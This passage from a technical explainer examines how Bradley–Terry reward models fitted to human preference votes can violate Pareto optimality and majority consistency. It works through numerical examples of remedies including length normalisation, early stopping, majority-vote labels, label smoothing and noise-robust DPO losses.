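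They show the effect of a budget with one voter and no disagreement, fixing the length of the weight vector at one. The voter's weights are (0.2, 1), and the responses are $a$ at (1, 0), $b$ at (0, 0) and $c$ at (−0.01, 0.01), so the voter's utilities are 0.2 for $a$, 0.008 for $c$ and 0 for $b$. Scaled to length one, the voter's weights order all three responses correctly, with a total loss of 1.89 over the three pairs. The vector (1, 0) puts $c$ below $b$ but has a total loss of 1.32, because it makes the gaps between $a$ and the other two about five times as wide. The best vector lies very close to (1, 0). Without the length limit, multiplying (0.2, 1) by a large number would fit every vote.

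Adding one feature could remove the conflict in both the four-response example and the length example, so we might expect more flexible reward models to avoid the problem.

### Polynomials and small neural networks

A more flexible reward model helps on a fixed set of responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for any fixed level of flexibility, the fit can still fail on a larger set. Their Theorem 1 covers rewards that are polynomials of the features, up to any chosen degree, and losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is. For every degree $k$, there is a set of $k(k+1)+2$ responses for which the best fit violates both axioms, even with two features and three voters. That means 4 responses for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 14 for a cubic.

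The proof uses the extra responses to remove the extra flexibility. It leaves out the near-copy and finds the scores that fit best when each response can take any score. It then places the responses so that the linear reward $-x-y$ gives exactly those scores. Each of $k$ parallel lines holds $k+1$ responses, arranged so that no other polynomial of degree at most $k$ gives the same scores. The best polynomial is therefore $-x-y$, which decreases in both features. Moving the near-copy a small enough distance, to a point that is better on both features, leaves the fit almost unchanged.

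Theorem 3 extends the failure of Pareto optimality to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the plane into regions and is linear within each, with at most 4 regions for two hidden units and 56 for ten. The proof places three times as many responses as there are regions along each section of a bent reward surface, so at least three in each section share a region. Three points that are not on a line determine a linear function, so every best-fitting network must match the surface near the unanimous pair, where the reward falls in a direction that every voter prefers. The construction needs 27 responses for two hidden units and 1,683 for ten. The theorem also assumes that the network's parameters are bounded.

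Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result holds for networks of any fixed depth and width on top of a frozen embedding, and for transformers of a fixed architecture. In all these results, the set of responses depends on the model. If the responses are held fixed, a flexible enough reward can give each one its own score and so keep the unanimous preferences, as a tabular reward does. Developers who train the whole language model, including the embedding, may be close to that situation on their training data, but they have less protection on responses that nobody has voted on.

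### Dividing out the length

The unanimous preference is reversed because its feature difference is short. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss, so that all the differences are equally long. A voter with a linear utility would still make the same choices, because scaling a difference never changes which response is better. In the four-response example, dividing by length multiplies the difference between $c'$ and $c$ by 71 and divides the difference between $a$ and $c$ by 10.

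The refitted weights are both positive, 1.35 on helpfulness and 0.63 on harmlessness, so the reward is consistent with the unanimous preference. On the rescaled data, the model predicts that $c'$ beats $c$ 80% of the time.

Rescaling leaves response $b$ 0.55 below $c$, although 60% of the voters prefer $b$. It also breaks the usual link between reward gaps and win rates. The model has to score each response from its original features, because a single response has no difference to rescale. On those features, $a$ scores 7.0 above $c$, which would normally mean a win rate of 99.9%, but the votes split 60 to 40. Rescaling may also amplify noise. If two paraphrases differ only because of noise in the embedding, the method gives that difference as much influence as a real contrast between two answers.

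Rescaling the differences to equal length does not guarantee Pareto optimality either, because many disputed comparisons in similar directions can still outweigh one unanimous comparison. In the example, all five disputed differences trade harmlessness for helpfulness. If each had about 95 times as many votes as the unanimous pair, the model would again reverse the unanimous preference, even after rescaling.

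### Even coverage of directions

A guarantee also requires comparisons that cover all directions evenly. Hollender and Kraiczy's Theorem 4 assumes that feature differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, and that at least two voters prefer different directions. The loss must be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. Any linear reward that minimizes the loss is then Pareto optimal in a strong sense, because it rises in every direction that all the voters prefer, even if no comparison in the data points exactly that way.

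The proof relies on symmetry. With even coverage, a voter's total loss depends only on the length of the weight vector and its angle to the voter's own vector, and a smaller angle gives a smaller loss. If the weights go against a direction that everyone prefers, turning them towards that direction without changing their length can reduce their angle to every voter's vector. Every voter's loss then falls, so the original weights were not optimal.

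For the Bradley–Terry loss, the condition at the optimum also shows where the weights end up. Let $q(x)$ be the share of votes in favour of direction $x$. The condition is

$$\int x\,\sigma(\theta\cdot x)\,dx = \int x\,q(x)\,dx$$

where both integrals run over all directions. By symmetry, the left side is a positive multiple of $\theta$. Each voter contributes to the right side a vector along that voter's own direction, and all these vectors have the same length. So $\theta$ points along the average of the voters' unit vectors. With 60 helpfulness voters and 40 harmlessness voters, the weights are in the ratio 3 to 2, and any direction that both groups prefer has a positive reward.

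The lengths may vary, provided that they are bounded and that their distribution is the same for every direction and every voter. Proposition 1 shows that the fit can reverse a unanimous preference when length depends on direction. Its comparisons cover all directions evenly but are slightly longer vertically than horizontally, so their endpoints trace an ellipse. Two groups of voters, almost equal in number, have almost opposite preferences, so only a narrow range of directions is preferred by both. A longer vertical difference needs a smaller vertical weight to produce the same gap, so the fit tilts away from the vertical. If the vertical differences are 10% longer, the tilt is about one degree, which is enough to cause the reversal when the groups are opposed closely enough.

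This narrows an earlier claim. In the abstract of the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hollender and Kraiczy wrote that with uniform coverage, broad classes of losses "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees". The revised paper adds the condition on lengths and limits the guarantee to Pareto optimality. (GPT-6 completed the proof of Proposition 1, which the two authors then verified.)

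Pairwise majority consistency fails for strictly convex losses even with uniform directions and equal lengths (Theorem 5). In the 60–40 example, the 60 helpfulness voters are a majority on every pair, so the axiom requires a reward that depends on helpfulness alone. But the fitted weights point along (0.6, 0.4), so a change that adds 1 to helpfulness and subtracts 2 from harmlessness lowers the reward, although 60% of the voters prefer it.

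Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the axiom is desirable here. When the helpfulness group shrinks from 51% to 49%, the axiom requires the reward to switch from helpfulness alone to harmlessness alone, while the Bradley–Terry weights barely change. A developer who wants a compromise between principles would probably prefer the Bradley–Terry behaviour.

Comparisons cover real embedding spaces unevenly, because a model with 768 features has far more directions than any dataset can sample densely. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for overrepresented directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. A developer could then reweight the comparisons or collect new ones where coverage is thin. They leave open how many comparisons this would take and whether even coverage has a natural definition in an embedding space. A developer may also have good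 reason to leave the data uneven if some directions matter more to users.

Ge and colleagues avoid these questions by dropping the loss. Their method, leximax Copeland subject to PO, counts how many other responses each response beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the highest count among those that some linear reward could place there without reversing a unanimous preference. They prove that the method satisfies both axioms when each voter's ranking comes from a linear reward. In the four-response example, it returns $a, b, c', c$. The method requires only the direction of each majority and a list of the unanimous pairs, and it produces a ranking without meaningful reward gaps.

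## One label per comparison: when every pair looks unanimous

Most preference datasets hold one vote per pair, which is too few to identify the majorities that leximax Copeland needs. With one vote, the observed win rate is either zero or one, and no finite reward gap matches it. A pair with a 55% majority looks the same as a pair with a 99% majority whenever the vote goes to the majority's choice, which happens 55% of the time for the first and 99% for the second.

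### When the best scores are finite

Ford's condition for a finite optimum is easier to picture as a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each vote. In a tabular fit, the best scores are finite exactly when every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows, possibly through other responses. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) calls such a graph strongly connected. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* points out that linking all the responses through comparisons is not enough, and that the condition can't be checked until the votes are in.

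Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the fitted win rate for each pair when the condition fails. If chains of wins run both ways between two responses, the rate lies strictly between zero and one. If they run one way only, it is exactly one for the response on the winning end. If there is no chain in either direction, any rate fits the votes equally well.

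Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $a$, and all three beat $d$, with one vote on each pair. A chain of wins leads from each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ to the other two, so the gaps between their scores stay finite, and by symmetry the fit gives them equal scores. Because $d$ never wins, its score falls without limit below theirs.

When three responses have one vote on every pair, the fitted scores are finite only if the votes form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If every vote were a coin flip, the scores would be finite 25% of the time for three responses, 53% for five and 80% for seven. Lopsided pairs make this rarer, because finite scores require a chain of wins from every response to every other, and a chain from a weaker response to a stronger one must include an upset. In a typical reward dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so no chain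 leads from the loser back to the winner, and a tabular reward, which gives each response its own score, has no finite optimum.

### What keeps the gaps finite

Developers don't usually notice the missing optimum, because they penalise large weights or stop training after a while. Take one label and one feature, with a feature difference of 1. Weight decay adds a penalty of $\lambda w^2/2$ to the loss, and the best weight then satisfies

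$$\sigma(-w) = \lambda w$$

Without a penalty, gradient descent in small steps from zero follows

$$w + e^{w} = 1 + t$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the step size.

| Limit on the weight | Reward gap | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 1.63 | 83.7% |
| Weight decay, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 3.36 | 96.6% |
| Weight decay, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| Stop at $t = 10$ | 2.18 | 89.8% |
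| Stop at $t = 100$ | 4.57 | 99.0% |
| Stop at $t = 1{,}000$ | 6.90 | 99.9% |

Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the reward gap. The predicted win rate depends on the developer's settings, not on what share of people would have voted the same way. If 55% of people would prefer one response and the single vote goes to that response, the pair gets the same gap as a pair where 99% would agree.

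The two limits also behave alike in larger models. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) compare the weights at each step of gradient descent with the weights that minimize the penalized loss at each penalty strength. For smooth convex losses, every stopping time has a matching penalty strength. The two sets of weights point within 45 degrees of each other, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

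### The order that single labels produce

Each label on its own is fit best by an infinite reward gap, so a lopsided pair can no longer outweigh a contested one. Xiao and colleagues use this in Theorem 3.3 to show that reward modelling satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency when each pair has at most one labeller. They present the theorem as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice even though the Bradley–Terry fit violates both axioms in general.

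The proof uses the lemma behind the Borda result. When every pair has one label, the Borda score of a response is the number of comparisons it won, and a tabular fit orders responses by that number. If the labels agree with a single ranking of $n$ responses, the first wins $n-1$ comparisons, the second wins $n-2$ and so on, so the fit returns that ranking.

The argument has a gap that can be closed. The lemma sets the derivative of the loss to zero, which assumes a finite optimum. But a response that wins all its labels has no arrow pointing to it, so no finite optimum exists whenever either axiom applies. Ge and colleagues handle the same problem by accepting any ranking that comes from weights arbitrarily close to optimal. Under that convention the theorem holds, because the loss can approach its lower limit only if the winner's gaps all grow in the direction of its labels. Adding the small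 penalty on squared scores from the Borda proof also closes the gap.

The larger limitation is that the "majority" in the theorem is one person per pair. Suppose a different randomly chosen voter labels each pair in the 100-voter profile, where most people rank $b$ first, $a$ second and $c$ last. The labels agree with all three majorities with probability 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.55, or about 33%.

| Order of the fitted scores | Probability |
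|---|---|
| b, a, c (the majority's order) | 32.7% |
| a, b, c | 26.7% |
| a, c, b | 17.8% |
| Three-way tie, from a cycle | 22.1% |
| Any other order | 0.7% |

Response $a$ comes first in about 45% of the draws and $b$ in 33%. The fit follows the majority of the labels it was given, but the number of labels a response wins equals its Borda score on average, so over many draws the Borda winner wins the most labels.

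With more responses, single labels become very unlikely to match the majority preference on every pair. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 pairs, and if every majority were 90%, the labels would match all 45 less than 1% of the time. So Theorem 3.3 is correct about the labels but gives little reason to expect the reward to follow what most people prefer.

### Shared features average single votes

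The theorem also assumes free scores. With shared features, single votes on similar pairs combine. Suppose $n$ pairs on different prompts have the same feature difference $d$, and a label $y_i$ of 1 or 0 records each vote. Their total pull is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-\sigma(\theta\cdot d)\big)\,d = n\,\big(\bar y-\sigma(\theta\cdot d)\big)\,d$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label. The right-hand side is the pull of one pair with $n$ votes and a win rate of $\bar y$. The model cannot distinguish a thousand prompts with one vote each from a single prompt with a thousand votes.

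The length example therefore gives the same result with one vote per comparison. Suppose there are 1,200 prompts. On 200 of them, the shorter answer breaks off and 99% of people prefer the longer one. On the other 1,000, both answers are complete and 55% of people prefer the shorter one. The longer answer wins about 198 + 450 = 648 labels, or 54%, so the weight on length is 0.16, the same as with one lopsided pair, five contested pairs and 100 votes on each. The model therefore prefers the longer answer on all 1,000 contested prompts, against the majority. Sampling noise is unlikely to prevent this, since the expected total is about three standard deviations above 600, which is half the labels.

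Real networks have enough features to treat prompts separately, so how much they average across prompts depends on training. Suppose a model trained only on the 1,000 contested prompts has one shared weight for brevity and one private feature for each prompt. About 550 labels favour the shorter answer and 450 the longer. At the start, the gradient on the shared weight is 550/2 − 450/2 = 50 and the gradient on each private weight is 0.5, so the shared weight moves a hundred times as fast. It has almost reached 0.20 by the time the private weights have moved about 0.01, and the model predicts close to 55% for the shorter answer on every prompt. If training continues long enough, the private weights grow until the model fits every label, including the 450 that went against the majority.

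Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for data with one noisy label per example. They assume that features follow a normal distribution and that a linear logistic model, like the linear Bradley–Terry model, generates the labels. If training stops at the best time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow, even when features outnumber labels. If training instead runs to convergence when features outnumber labels, the expected loss on new data is infinite and the probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant amount. In their simulation with 2,000 features and 1,000 labels, the loss and error rate on new data were both low when training stopped at a well-chosen time, and both rose once the model began to fit every label.

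The stopping time in the theorem depends on the true weights, so a developer can't compute it and has to approximate it using held-out votes. The guarantee about probabilities also requires the logistic model to be true. Without that assumption, early stopping still brings the loss close to the best that any linear reward can achieve. But in the length example the best linear reward reverses the contested pairs, so early stopping restores both the influence of win rates and those reversals.

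### Training until every label fits

If the feature differences in a dataset are linearly independent, some weights fit every label, whichever response won each comparison, and the data are called separable. A linear reward with 12,288 features can fit up to 12,288 such comparisons, and a network that also trains its embedding can fit many more.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show which weights gradient descent finds in that case. The loss falls towards zero and the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the training time. Their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution $\hat\theta$, the shortest weight vector that gives every chosen response a lead of at least 1:

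$$\theta(t) \approx \hat\theta\,\ln t$$

A label has less influence on the weights as the model fits it better. When the reward gap is $g$ in the right direction, the residual is about $e^{-g}$, so a label with a gap of 5 has about 150 times the influence of one with a gap of 10. As the weights grow, only the comparisons with the narrowest gaps still matter.

A small example has two features, length and accuracy. In 99 comparisons, the chosen answer is longer by 1 and more accurate by 4. In one other comparison, the chosen answer is shorter by 1 and more accurate by 1. The 99 comparisons dominate early in training, so the weight on length rises above zero. It turns negative once the model predicts about 91% on the odd comparison. In the limit, the weights point along (−1, 1), the direction of the odd comparison's feature difference. The score gap between the chosen and rejected answers is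 one and a half times as wide in the other 99 comparisons, and those have no influence on the final direction. The model ends up preferring the shorter of two equally accurate answers because of a single comparison.

When each comparison has only one label, lopsided comparisons are less likely to dominate. A label goes against the majority 1 time in 100 on a pair where 99% of people agree, and 45 times in 100 on a pair where 55% agree. Labels that contradict the general pattern are the hardest to fit, so long training probably gives the most influence to minority labels on contested pairs.

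It is less clear how far this goes in practice, because the weights approach the limiting direction very slowly. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the error in the direction shrinks only like $1/\ln t$. The result also depends on the optimiser. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, fitted every label but did not approach the maximum-margin direction even after two million passes through the data. Weight decay leads to the same direction as gradient descent only when the penalty is vanishingly small.

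Soudry and colleagues see a benefit in long training. They trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes, and between the 50th pass and the last, its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They advise developers to monitor the error rate rather than the loss. If the same happened in a reward model, it would order answers better but badly exaggerate the gaps between their scores. People rarely disagree about what an image shows, though, and they often disagree about which answer is better. Wu and colleagues study labels with a constant amount of noise, which is closer to preference data. For a broad class of problems in that setting, any method that fits every label needs exponentially many samples to order new examples nearly as well as possible, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

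### Majority-vote labels

A developer who can afford several votes per pair could remove the stray votes before training by giving each pair a single label, the majority's choice. This is the most drastic way to stop lopsided comparisons from dominating.

Xiao and colleagues' Lemma 3.5 shows that a tabular Bradley–Terry fit to such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by their number of majority wins, the same count that leximax Copeland uses. In the 100-voter profile, it therefore returns the majority's order. By their Theorem 3.4, the method also satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. Pareto optimality holds because, when everyone ranks $x$ above $y$, $x$ beats $y$ and every response that $y$ beats.

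The method needs enough votes per pair to identify the majority. In the 100-voter profile, the chance of getting all three majorities right is 33% with one random voter per pair, 37% with three, and about 83% with 101. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs far more labellers and data, and that on existing public datasets it is the same as ordinary training.

Majority voting also discards information that Xiao and colleagues consider important elsewhere in the same paper. They propose that if 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the language model should produce it 60% of the time. An ordinary fit preserves this 60–40 split when some set of scores matches all the win rates. After majority voting, the gap between the two scores grows without limit, and a model that matched the scores would hardly ever produce the response that 40% of people prefer.

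With linear features, only some of the guarantees remain. Ge and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.6 that fitting a linear reward to majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss. If some weights produce the majority's ranking, scaling them up pushes the loss on every label toward its minimum, while any other ranking leaves at least one label with a loss of $\ell(0)$ or more. In the four-response example with the near-copy $c'$, a reward that depends only on helpfulness produces the majority's ranking, so majority labels keep the unanimous preference from being reversed.

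By Theorem 3.7, every linear method that uses only the direction of each majority violates Pareto optimality for some set of voters. In the proof, the majorities form a ranking that no linear reward can produce, so the method must contradict at least one of them. For any ranking it returns, some set of voters with the same majorities unanimously disagrees with the order of one pair. The method can't identify that pair, because a unanimous vote and a bare majority produce the same label. Leximax Copeland therefore needs a separate list of unanimous pairs.

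Majority labels can also make a model worse when it has few features. If the 1,200 prompts in the length example each had many votes, majority voting would give 200 labels to the longer answer and 1,000 to the shorter. The weight on length would be −1.61, so the model would order the contested pairs correctly but predict that only 17% of people prefer a complete answer to one that breaks off, when 99% do.

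## Label smoothing applied to the same examples

Majority voting pushes every win rate to zero or one. Label smoothing moves every win rate towards one half, by giving a fraction $s$ of each label's weight, the flip rate, to the response the voter rejected. At a flip rate of 5%, a vote for the longer of two answers counts as 0.95 of a vote for that answer and 0.05 of a vote for the shorter one. A pair with win rate $p$ then enters the fit with win rate

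$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p) = p + s - 2sp$$

When the gap in favour of the voter's choice is $g$, one vote adds a loss of

$$(1-s)\ln(1+e^{-g}) + s\ln(1+e^{g}) = \ln(1+e^{-g}) + s\,g$$

The two sides are equal because $\ln(1+e^{g}) = g + \ln(1+e^{-g})$. The right-hand side is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty of $s$ per unit of gap. For a unanimous pair, the loss is lowest where $\sigma(g) = 1-s$, at a gap of $\ln((1-s)/s)$. No pair's loss is lowest at a wider gap.

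| Win rate | Smoothed win rate, $s=0.05$ | Gap needed before | Gap needed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54.5% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 59.0% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 86.0% | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 94.1% | 4.60 | 2.77 |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 6.91 | 2.93 |
| 100% | 95.0% | no finite gap | 2.94 |

Label smoothing shrinks the reward gap by 40% at 99% agreement and by 10% at 55% agreement. The gap at 99% is then 15 times as wide as the gap at 55%, down from 23 times without smoothing.

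Label smoothing also prevents infinite scores. Every vote gives some weight to the losing response, so a tabular fit has a finite optimum whenever comparisons link all the responses. But with one label per pair, the smoothed labels don't distinguish a 55% pair from a 99% pair, and a model flexible enough to fit every label gives both a score gap of 2.94.

Smoothing also doesn't stop one unusual label from determining a weight. In the earlier example, where 99 comparisons pointed one way and one pointed another, long training led to a negative weight on length. With 5% smoothing, the loss is lowest when the gap is 2.94 for both kinds of comparison, which requires weights of −1.77 on length and 1.18 on accuracy. The length penalty is now larger relative to the accuracy weight than it was without smoothing.

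### Orders that smoothing cannot change

Subtracting one half from the smoothed win rate gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2s)\,(p-\tfrac12)$$

Label smoothing shrinks every pair's distance from a tie by the same factor, which is 0.9 at a flip rate of 5%. This is enough to show that smoothing leaves the order unchanged in two of the earlier cases.

With one shared feature, the fitted weight has the same sign as the sum of net votes times feature differences. Smoothing with flip rate $s$ multiplies each pair's net votes by $1-2s$, so the sum keeps its sign when $s$ is below one half. In the length example with nine contested pairs, smoothing at 5% reduces the weight from 0.016 to 0.014, and the model still reverses all nine. With ten contested pairs, the weight stays negative after smoothing, and the model still ranks the broken-off answer above the complete one.

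For a tabular fit with the same number of votes on every pair, the order of the scores is the order of the Borda scores. Among $N$ responses, smoothing changes the Borda score of response $k$ to

$$B'_k = \sum_{j\neq k}\big(p_{kj}+s-2s\,p_{kj}\big) = (1-2s)\,B_k + s\,(N-1)$$

The constant $s(N-1)$ is the same for every response and $1-2s$ is positive, so the order cannot change. In the 100-voter profile, where the majority's favourite $b$ came second, smoothing at 5% changes the Borda scores from 1.44, 1.15 and 0.41 to 1.396, 1.135 and 0.469. The fitted scores are then 1.39 for $a$, 1.00 for $b$ and 0 for $c$. The lead of $a$ over $b$ shrinks from 0.44 to 0.39, and the model predicts that $b$ wins 40.4% of the votes against $a$, up from 39.1%. Response $a$ would stay in first place even at a flip rate of 49%.

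Smoothing at 5% doesn't help either in the four-response example with a near-duplicate, which neither proof covers because it has two features. It shrinks both weights by about a tenth but leaves them negative, so the model still scores $c$ above $c'$ although every voter prefers $c'$. It also reduces the unanimous pair's influence on the weights, because the pair's residual falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

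### The four-response chain

Smoothing can change the order of responses when a fit sums log-odds along a chain. In the four-response chain, one 99% step links $a$ to $c$ and two 90% steps link $b$ to $c$, so $a$ ranks above $b$ only if the log-odds gap at 99% is more than twice the gap at 90%. Without smoothing it is 2.09 times as large, and $a$ leads. Smoothing with a flip rate of 5% cuts the ratio to 1.53, so $b$ leads.

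| Flip rate | Gap between a and c | Gap between b and c | Lead of a over b | Predicted win rate of a over b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.60 | 4.39 | 0.20 | 55.0% |
| 0.3% | 4.33 | 4.34 | −0.01 | 49.8% |
| 1% | 3.90 | 4.22 | −0.32 | 42.1% |
| 5% | 2.77 | 3.63 | −0.86 | 29.7% |

The order of $a$ and $b$ switches at a flip rate of about 0.29%. Over 100 votes, this adds about 0.28 of a dissenting vote to the one that $a$ already had. If 55% of people would choose $b$ over $a$, the new order is correct. At a flip rate of 0.7% the model also gets the size of the gap right, predicting about 55% for $b$. At 5% it predicts 70%, and its error in log-odds is 0.66, larger than the error of 0.40 without smoothing.

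Now suppose that 55% of people would choose $a$ over $b$. The three observed pairs are unchanged, so the fits are the same as before, but now the model without smoothing has the right order and exactly the right win rate. Any flip rate above 0.29% puts $b$ first, against the majority. If each of the three pairs has 1,000 votes and the flip rate is 5%, it takes about 500 direct votes between $a$ and $b$, with 55% for $a$, to bring $a$'s score back level with $b$'s.

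A developer cannot tell from the votes on the three pairs which case applies. The second case is more worrying because smoothing can cause a reversal even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly true. If the missing pairs also follow the model and people vote equally often on all six pairs, the Borda argument applies and $a$ stays first at every flip rate.

The reversal arises because, even if one set of scores matches all the original win rates exactly, generally no set matches all the smoothed ones. Suppose response A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The two score gaps add up to 4.39, which corresponds to A beating C 98.8% of the time. After smoothing at 5%, the two gaps add up to 3.63, but A's win rate against C falls from 98.8% to 93.9%, which corresponds to a gap of only 2.73.

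Smoothing also often leaves unchanged an order that lopsided votes have decided. In the pooled example from Noothigattu and colleagues, two 100-to-1 comparisons put $z$ ahead of $x$ even though the direct vote favored $x$. Smoothing at 5% only reduces the lead from 3.9 to 3.2, and the model still predicts that $z$ wins 96% of the time. Both lopsided gaps raise $z$ relative to $x$, so narrowing them doesn't change which response comes first.

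### Softening labels, modelling errors and correcting for them

Papers and software use a flip rate for three purposes. A developer may use it to soften labels so that the model doesn't become too confident. A developer who believes that some recorded votes are wrong, for instance because people clicked the wrong button, may put it into the likelihood as the error rate. Or a developer may use it to adjust the loss so that the errors cancel on average.

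*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives a loss for each. The paper is mainly about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with a response's score proportional to the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model.

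The smoothed loss is the one above. Chowdhury and colleagues credit its use in DPO to Eric Mitchell's 2023 note on noisy preferences, which called the method conservative DPO.

Putting an error rate of $s$ into the likelihood changes the prediction instead of the label. If the voter would truly choose the recorded response with probability $\sigma(g)$, the chance of seeing that record is $(1-s)\,\sigma(g) + s\,\sigma(-g)$, and the loss is

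$$-\ln\big[(1-s)\,\sigma(g) + s\,\sigma(-g)\big]$$

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the smoothed loss is never smaller than this one. The two losses have different minima, though this relationship makes them easy to confuse.

The corrected loss subtracts the opposite vote instead of adding it:

$$\frac{(1-s)\ln(1+e^{-g}) - s\ln(1+e^{g})}{1-2s} = \ln(1+e^{-g}) - \frac{s}{1-2s}\,g$$

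The corrected loss, averaged over random errors at rate $s$, equals the ordinary loss on the votes people meant to cast. Compared with the ordinary loss, smoothing raises the loss when the gap $g$ is wide, and the correction lowers it. Chowdhury and colleagues express the same contrast through the gradient. A vote's residual under the ordinary loss is $\sigma(-g)$. Smoothing subtracts $s$ from it, and the correction adds $s/(1-2s)$.

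Suppose 5% of votes are recorded backwards. A pair with a true win rate of 99% then has a recorded win rate of 94.1%, and a 55% pair has one of 54.5%.

| Fit | Gap on the true 99% pair | Gap on the true 55% pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, no recording errors | 4.60 | 0.20 |
| Ordinary loss, 5% errors | 2.77 | 0.18 |
| Smoothed loss, 5% errors | 2.16 | 0.16 |
| Errors in the likelihood, 5% errors | 4.60 | 0.20 |
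| Corrected loss, 5% errors | 4.60 | 0.20 |

Smoothing clean votes at 5% has the same effect on average as recording 5% of them backwards. Recording errors already multiply each win rate's distance from one half by 0.9, and smoothing multiplies it by 0.9 again. Smoothing is therefore a poor way to recover the true win rates, though it may still help a model that would otherwise overfit.

Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the smoothed loss and the error-rate likelihood as biased, since neither equals the clean loss on average. For the likelihood, this objection is weaker than it looks, because its minimum is at the true win rates when there are enough votes and the scores can match every win rate, as the table shows. Stray votes also affect the likelihood less than the corrected loss. With an error rate of 5%, a single vote never adds more than about 3.0 to the likelihood's loss, so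 a vote against a very wide gap has almost no gradient. Under the corrected loss, the gradient from such a vote is slightly above one in size. However, the likelihood's loss isn't convex, so training may settle on a poor solution.

In the four-response chain, smoothing and correcting work in opposite directions. Correcting for a 0.3% error rate widens $a$'s lead over $b$ from 0.20 to 0.50. Correcting for a 1% error rate treats the only vote against $a$ as an error, which makes the gap between $a$ and $c$ infinite.

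Software makes confusion likely because the argument `label_smoothing` has different meanings in different losses. In an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, it sets the noise rate for conservative DPO and is also used for the corrected loss. On the library's current page, *DPO Trainer*, it is the probability of a flipped label in the corrected loss, and another loss requires it to be above zero, with a recommended value of 0.001. PyTorch describes the argument of that name in its own DPO loss as encoding "uncertainty about the labels", which could mean any of the three purposes. Setting it to 0.1 could narrow or widen the gaps on lopsided pairs, depending on the loss.

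### Errors and honest disagreement

Both the error-rate likelihood and the correction assume that a minority vote can be a mistake. *ROPO* (2024) cites several studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones, as do Chowdhury and colleagues. If a pair splits 55 to 45, treating the majority's choice as the truth means counting 45% of the votes as wrong, even if every voter chose carefully.

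Using such a figure as an error rate would distort the scores. At an assumed error rate of 20%, the correction turns a recorded win rate of 75% into 92% and a recorded 55% into 58%. Any pair with a recorded win rate above 80% has no finite score gap. If the minority votes were honest, the correction has turned moderate majorities into near-unanimous ones, and smoothing would have done the opposite. The right choice depends on why people disagreed, which a single vote per pair cannot show.

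### Experiments with smoothed and corrected losses

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on film reviews from IMDb. They gave a small language model, GPT-2 Large, the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of each review and had it write four continuations. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only the pairs of continuations whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which gave 10,000 comparisons for training, then reversed 40% of the labels at random.

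| Training | Ordinary loss, clean labels | Ordinary loss, 40% reversed | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The figures are average rewards, where higher means a more positive review. Smoothing did worse than the ordinary loss in DPO but better when the team trained a reward model, the setting closer to Bradley–Terry reward models. Even in DPO, the ranking depended on when training stopped. The ordinary loss was ahead at four of the five checkpoints, but at 400 steps its average reward had fallen to 0.72, while smoothing's was 0.82.

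The correction did best in both rows, but the test favours it because the errors are random, independent of the pair and common. The test also provides little evidence about contested comparisons, because the sentiment classifier gave every pair a clear winner. Under Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, errors at rate $s$ multiply the number of comparisons needed by about $1/(1-2s)^2$, which is 25 at a 40% error rate.

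They also used Anthropic's helpful and harmless comparisons, whose error rate is unknown. They tried flip rates from 10% to 40% for the corrected loss, found that 10% worked best, and used it for smoothing too. A judging model compared each trained model's answers with those people had preferred in the data. With GPT-2 Large, the ordinary loss improved the win rate over the starting model's by 22.2%, the smoothed loss by 18.3% and the corrected loss by 24.3%. With Llama-2-7B, the improvements were 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%. Smoothing came last both times, but they hadn't tuned its flip rate separately.

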